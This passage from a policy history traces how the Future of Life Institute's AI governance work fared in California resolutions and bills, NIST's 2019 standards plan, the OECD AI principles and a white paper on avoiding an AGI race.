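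AB 594, by the Democrat Rudy Salas, is the clearest case of ACR 215 having some later effect. Its March version would have created a chief AI officer for the state and a commission whose tasks included developing an ethical framework "informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles". In the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *AB 594* (2019), staff cited ACR 215 and concluded that the bill was "consistent with prior public policies supported by this Legislature". Seven months after legislators adopted a general statement, committee staff treated it as a reason to favour a more concrete proposal, as its supporters could reasonably have hoped. However, the commission's advice would not have bound anyone.

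None of the three became law:

- AB 976 passed the Assembly 78–0 in May and a Senate policy committee 16–0 in June. LegiScan's *CA AB976* (2019) shows that it then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where the committee sets aside bills that would cost money. The committee held it there on 30 August, exactly a year after the Senate had adopted ACR 215.
- AB 459 could take effect only if AB 976 did, so it had no future after that. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) gives its formal end as 3 February 2020.
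- AB 594 reached the governor in a weaker form. In California Legislature's *AB 594* (2019), the Department of Technology would have had to adopt guidelines for the state's use of AI. The list of required standards included "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good" but no longer named the Asilomar principles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 2 October.

Newsom (2019) wrote that legislation was "not necessary" because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating AI and a new Future of Work Commission was studying AI's effect on jobs. He did not object to the principles or to ethical guidelines.

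Kiley had spent part of the year running unsuccessfully for the state Senate. Techwire's *Election Over, Kiley Pivots to Privacy Act, AI Issues* (2019) describes his return to work on technology, with AB 976 still pending. The dialogue he wanted had taken place, and legislators of both parties had written bills on AI. But the Little Hoover Commission's report probably did more to prompt those bills than ACR 215. AB 976 took its main proposal from that report, and only AB 594 used the principles directly.

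### A second attempt in 2023

Assemblyman Josh Hoover, another Republican, introduced ACR 96 on 12 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. It was almost the same resolution as ACR 215, with newer signature counts. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) reproduces the text, which counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" among those who had signed the principles. Those figures add up to 5,720, the total on FLI's page, so the resolution described every signatory outside the field as a leader, although anyone can sign.

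The privacy committee approved ACR 96 by 10–0, and the Assembly adopted it by 74–0 on 14 August on the consent calendar, which is for uncontested measures. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it stayed there until the session ended. No organisation, including FLI, had registered support or opposition. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, wrongly lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, which is the date the session ended.

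The official analysis, Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *ACR 96* (2023), casts doubt on the idea that ACR 215 had made Sacramento familiar with the principles five years earlier. Committee staff called the new measure "virtually identical" to the old one and thought the principles could help legislators considering bills on facial recognition or automated decisions. They also discussed the 30 May 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company heads called for action on the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. They had missed the part of the principles that FLI cared about most, since principle 21, which they had reprinted a page earlier, refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". They also described the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although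 none of the 23 mentions corporate profits.

### The contrast with SB 53

California later passed a binding law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It addresses some of the same concerns as principle 21 and sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks and must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

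There is no evidence that ACR 215 led to SB 53. The law's immediate origins were SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and a report by experts he then convened. The privacy committee that had first approved ACR 215 did schedule a hearing in May 2025, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), and listed Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, as the first speaker on its catastrophic risks panel. But by then legislators had seen ChatGPT and its successors, which are a much more likely reason for their interest than a 2018 resolution.

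## Contacts with Washington, the OECD and the United Nations

In 2019, while California's AI bills were still before the legislature, the federal government was making its first decisions about technical standards for AI. FLI sent one person to a workshop and another to the White House, and joined other organisations in two sets of written comments. One sentence from those comments appears in the final federal plan, and it is the clearest trace of FLI's AI policy work in Washington in these years.

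### What Washington was deciding

The Trump administration was at first wary of governing AI. When it announced a committee on AI in 2018, it said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not accept international commitments based on fear of the worst case. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper that Cussins Newman co-wrote that year with Duettmann, Afanasjeva and others, quoted the statement as a sign of a hands-off approach.

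On 11 February 2019 the president issued Executive Order 13859, mainly to keep the United States ahead in AI. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan how federal agencies should help develop standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST published the plan as *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019).

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out common rules or methods, such as how to test a product. In the United States, private bodies write most standards and companies adopt them voluntarily. The plan still mattered because a standard can become binding if an agency cites it in a regulation or a purchasing contract. NIST worked quickly. It published its request for information, *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), on 1 May, released a draft plan on 2 July and submitted the final version on 9 August.

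### A workshop and a meeting

Kumar (2019) reported in *FLI May, 2019 Newsletter* that Richard Mallah took part in NIST's workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on the plan. Cussins Newman met with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI June, 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

FLI did not report what Mallah contributed, whom Cussins Newman met or what they discussed. She may have discussed the standards plan, since the meeting fell between FLI's first comments to NIST and NIST's draft. She may also have discussed the draft principles for agencies that regulate AI, which OSTP and the White House budget office had issued by early 2020. The meeting shows that FLI could get an appointment, which is of some value to a small organisation, but there is no evidence that it changed a decision.

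### The case for safety standards

FLI sent the first set of written comments on 6 June with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and two researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cussins Newman was one of the four contacts, but she represented the Berkeley center. FLI's contact was Jared Brown, its senior adviser for government affairs.

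In *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), the organisations argued that the market would produce too few safety standards. Companies adopt a standard when customers ask for it, when it protects their reputation, or when it helps them in court. These incentives mostly apply to products on sale. Research processes aren't sold, so there is little demand for standards on how to do AI research safely, even though more capable systems could pose serious risks. The organisations concluded that the government would have to supply some of the money and effort.

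They suggested five kinds of standard:

- certificates showing that developers had trained and tested a system to cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs
- a scale for how well a system's decisions can be explained, and to whom
- explanations in the vocabulary of a particular field, such as finance or healthcare
- a safety process for research, for instance a checklist to complete before building a system
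- machine-readable declarations, so that a mapping service, for example, would disclose that sponsors had influenced its routes

The document's main argument was about safety research, but the summary at the front mistakenly lists the third idea twice and leaves out the fourth.

The organisations also wanted a national AI testbed at NIST and a signal that standards would become requirements in government contracts. They cited AB 459, Kiley's California bill, as an example of what public bodies needed.

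NIST accepted part of this reasoning. It made safety one of nine areas of focus and thought that safety standards would benefit from more research. But it warned that standards written too early may not fit the technology and can hold back innovation. That is a fair objection to several of the five ideas, which relied on research only a year or two old. The national testbed is not among the recommendations in the plan's summary.

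### What NIST changed

On 19 July the same organisations proposed ten changes to the NIST draft in their *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). Comparing the draft with the final plan shows what happened to most of them.

| Proposed change | Final plan |
|---|---|
| Add that standards should support robust, secure and safe AI | NIST added the sentence word for word |
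| Add "security" to the purposes of testing | NIST added it |
| Add "fairness and accountability" to the characteristics of trustworthy AI | NIST added accountability but not fairness |
| Delete a sentence leaving it to system owners to decide which risks to accept | NIST kept it, but added users and the limits of "existing regulations and policies" |
| Delete a sentence tying ethical considerations to the degree of risk | NIST kept it and made it more detailed |
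| Describe the products that agencies should buy as "safe and trustworthy" | NIST did not add the words |
| Ask agencies to be "principled, but flexible" in choosing standards | NIST asked only for flexibility |

The first row is the best evidence of influence. The draft listed two points on which there seemed to be some consensus, and the final plan added a third, that standards should help AI systems "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles".

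Most of those words came from the OECD, and the organisations told NIST that others had made the same point. But the whole sentence, including its opening, "Standards should facilitate", is identical to the one they proposed. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions on the draft. Unless another contained the same sentence, NIST took it from the organisations' submission.

FLI deserves only part of the credit. The first contact listed was Peter Cihon of Oxford, whose report on AI standards supplied part of the argument. The added sentence was fairly mild. It required no agency to act, and followed a passage in which NIST doubted there was yet enough scientific and technical basis for standards on ethical and social questions.

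### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, during NIST's consultation. All 36 member countries signed up to them, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles were the first AI policy guidelines that governments had agreed on together.

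The text has five principles for AI and five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research and international cooperation. It is soft law, so governments that adhere to it are expected to try to carry it out, but nobody can take them to court if they don't. The adherents updated the principles in May 2024 to reflect newer technology and policy, according to the OECD's overview.

FLI "strongly" endorsed the principles in its May newsletter, where Kumar praised their emphasis on robustness, security and safety and noted "their many similarities to the Asilomar Principles". A week after the launch, Cussins Newman argued for them at greater length in an opinion piece for The Hill, *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. She expected readers to be tired of non-binding AI principles and gave three reasons why these were different.

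Forty-two countries, including the United States, agreed to the OECD's AI principles at a time when international agreements were out of favour. Cussins Newman saw this as an answer to talk of an "AI cold war", though it was only a partial one because China, the other side in that supposed war, was not among the 42. The G20, which does include China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019.

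Her second reason was that the Trump administration, by supporting principles based on human rights and democracy, had committed itself to more than security and the economy. Until February 2019, she wrote, it had concentrated on those two subjects and had been fairly quiet about ethics. Its support for the principles was a real change of tone from the remark about imaginary beasts a year earlier.

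Third, she found the principles comprehensive and "judiciously forward-looking". They included continual reassessment of AI systems and their effects, which she considered essential preparation for more advanced AI.

She also predicted that American policymakers would soon use the principles, probably in NIST's plan. She then helped this along through the joint comments of 6 June, which urged NIST to write standards that put the OECD principles into practice. NIST cited the principles in both the draft and the final plan, but it might well have done so without the comments, because the United States had just adopted the principles.

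She ended by arguing that even if only a few powerful countries turned the principles into national policy, they might have enough influence over multinational AI companies to set a global standard. This depends on those governments passing rules, which the principles do not require.

### How close the two sets are

FLI was partly right about the similarities. The table is based on the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI* (2019) and on the OECD wording that FLI and its partners quoted to NIST.

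| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe and secure throughout a system's working life, verifiably so where feasible (6) | Robust, secure and safe throughout the life cycle, including under foreseeable misuse |
| Transparency | Explanations when a system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision (7, 8) | People should be able to understand outcomes and challenge them |
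| Accountability | Designers and builders share responsibility for the moral implications (9) | Those who develop, deploy or operate AI answer for its proper functioning |
| Rights and human control | Respect for human dignity and rights, and human choice over what to delegate (11, 16) | Respect for human rights and the rule of law, with human intervention where necessary |
| Limits of future AI | No strong assumptions about upper limits (19) | No counterpart |
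| Importance of advanced AI | Planning for a possible profound change in the history of life (20) | No counterpart |
| Catastrophic risk | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact (21) | Continual assessment and management of risks in general |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures (22) | No counterpart |
| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and all humanity (23) | A general aim of benefiting people and the planet |

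The OECD went further than FLI on transparency and accountability. It did not limit explanations to cases of harm and judicial decisions, and it covered organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. On safety, FLI had the advantage of asking for verification, though with heavy qualifications.

The OECD adopted the parts of FLI's agenda that many other organisations shared, but included almost nothing equivalent to the last five Asilomar principles, the distinctive part of that agenda. The nearest equivalent is its call for continual risk assessment, which Cussins Newman's third reason partly depended on. A government could use this call to justify work on catastrophic risk, but it could also comply fully by checking hiring software for bias, without ever considering catastrophe.

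### Whether FLI influenced the OECD

The OECD drew on a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group (OECD list of participants). It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD's (2024) account of the drafting.

There is no sign that FLI took part in developing the OECD principles. Its newsletters regularly listed meetings its staff attended, but FLI's only response to the principles was to endorse them. In her article, Cussins Newman credited the experts and claimed no role for herself or FLI.

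The OECD knew about the Asilomar principles. Its 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* mentions them in the chapter *AI policies and initiatives* and lists them in a table of guidelines. But the table has 26 entries, including guidelines from Google, Intel, a global trade union federation and the Japanese government, and the OECD called it "non-exhaustive". The OECD found that safety, transparency and accountability were common themes across such documents, so the experts could have taken those ideas from almost any of them, or from their own work. A borrowed phrase, or an idea found only in the Asilomar list, would be better evidence of influence, but the OECD text leaves out the most distinctive Asilomar ideas.

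Brown later made a broader claim in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast episode *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy*, where he said the Asilomar principles could be seen "replicated and informing many sets of principles since then". He gave no example of a text that had borrowed from them, though FLI was certainly early and some later authors must have read its list.

### Geneva, Princeton and San Francisco

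Cussins Newman also took part in several meetings that did not involve negotiating rules. In May 2019 she presented at AI for Good, a summit in Geneva organised by the UN's telecommunications agency. FLI's newsletter does not include the topic of her presentation.

Ariel Conn represented FLI at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which were the ones where governments had a decision to make. In August 2018 the delegates were choosing between negotiating a ban, discussing a political declaration and continuing to talk. They could act only by consensus, and Kumar reported that a handful of countries had blocked progress, so further talks were the likely result.

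That same month Cussins Newman went to Princeton, where a Partnership on AI group working on fairness, transparency and accountability was meeting for the second time. The Partnership brings together technology companies and non-profits. Its best practices were voluntary, but the joint comments to NIST treated them as a kind of standard. Companies that helped to write the practices might also be more willing to follow them.

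Her most substantial work outside government came from a strategy meeting on AGI in San Francisco on 7 June 2018, hosted by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies. She attended with Mallah (Kumar, 2018, *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*). The resulting white paper has ten authors, led by Allison Duettmann of Foresight. It includes a survey of national AI strategies, which looks very much like Cussins Newman's subject, although the paper does not credit that part to anyone.

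Duettmann and colleagues asked how great powers could avoid a race to build AGI, and thought such a race would be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race. Fear of mass death discourages countries from using nuclear weapons, whereas AGI promises enormous profits. Nuclear weapons are so expensive that only governments can realistically build them, but the cost of AI development was falling. Satellites can spot nuclear sites and launch pads, while a dangerous AI project may look like a harmless one.

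They also described how a race could turn into a war. As one country gets closer to AGI, its rivals have stronger reasons to stop it, perhaps by any means. The leading country could promise that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would struggle to prove this.

Their main proposals were these:

- Rivals should cooperate early on concrete matters with low stakes, so that they have precedents and working arrangements when the stakes rise.
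- Experts and decision-makers should build a community with enough mutual trust to coordinate quickly in a crisis.
- Governments and researchers should develop shared frameworks, curricula and benchmarks.
- Militaries could try to turn a race for capability into a race for security, predictability and control.

They also discussed a proposal for a UN treaty on beneficial AGI, with a global task force to enforce safety rules, but noted that international councils often lack the power to make members comply.

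The first proposal is the most useful because it does not require rivals to trust each other at the start. It also fits Cussins Newman's enthusiasm for the OECD principles, which were a low-stakes agreement that might lead to something stronger. But a country can cooperate sincerely on benchmarks and still race when it believes that AGI is close. The authors conceded that appeals to the common good might not outweigh the incentives to compete, and that their own mostly Western backgrounds limited their view. Their argument about monitoring now looks weaker, since the most capable AI models have turned out to need very large data centres.

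### Jared Brown and the turn to Brussels

Brown's appearance in the NIST comments of June 2019 is an early sign of a change in FLI's policy work. By August he was helping to plan an event on AI assurance at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (Kumar, 2019, *FLI August, 2019 Newsletter*). While Cussins Newman knew the field of AI policy, Brown knew how the federal government worked, having been an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, and worked on homeland security at the Department of Transportation.

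On the podcast in February 2020, Brown argued that governments were starting to move from principles to binding rules. He thought they revisited a subject only every five or even ten years, so anyone who brought a good idea late would probably miss the chance to influence the rules. He wanted people worried about AGI to work on ordinary AI policy right away and to make the first rules flexible enough to cover much more powerful systems.

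The other guest, Nicolas Moës, represented The Future Society in Brussels. He thought it was politically unfeasible to raise AGI with most policymakers there. But he noted that legislators often copy old provisions into new laws, so a requirement for robustness might survive long after the people who wrote it had lost their influence.

FLI was still focused on Washington. It described Brown's job as influencing "the U.S. policymaking process" and continued to comment on NIST's work, including the agency's framework for managing AI risks, in its *Response to the request for Information*. In 2024 it was advising NIST on another executive order (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

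FLI turned to Brussels as the EU moved towards legislation. The European Commission published a white paper on AI on 19 February 2020, the day after the podcast appeared, and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. FLI then pressed for the act to cover general-purpose AI systems, which the proposal had not specifically addressed. The final act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. FLI was one of many organisations that had asked for these duties.
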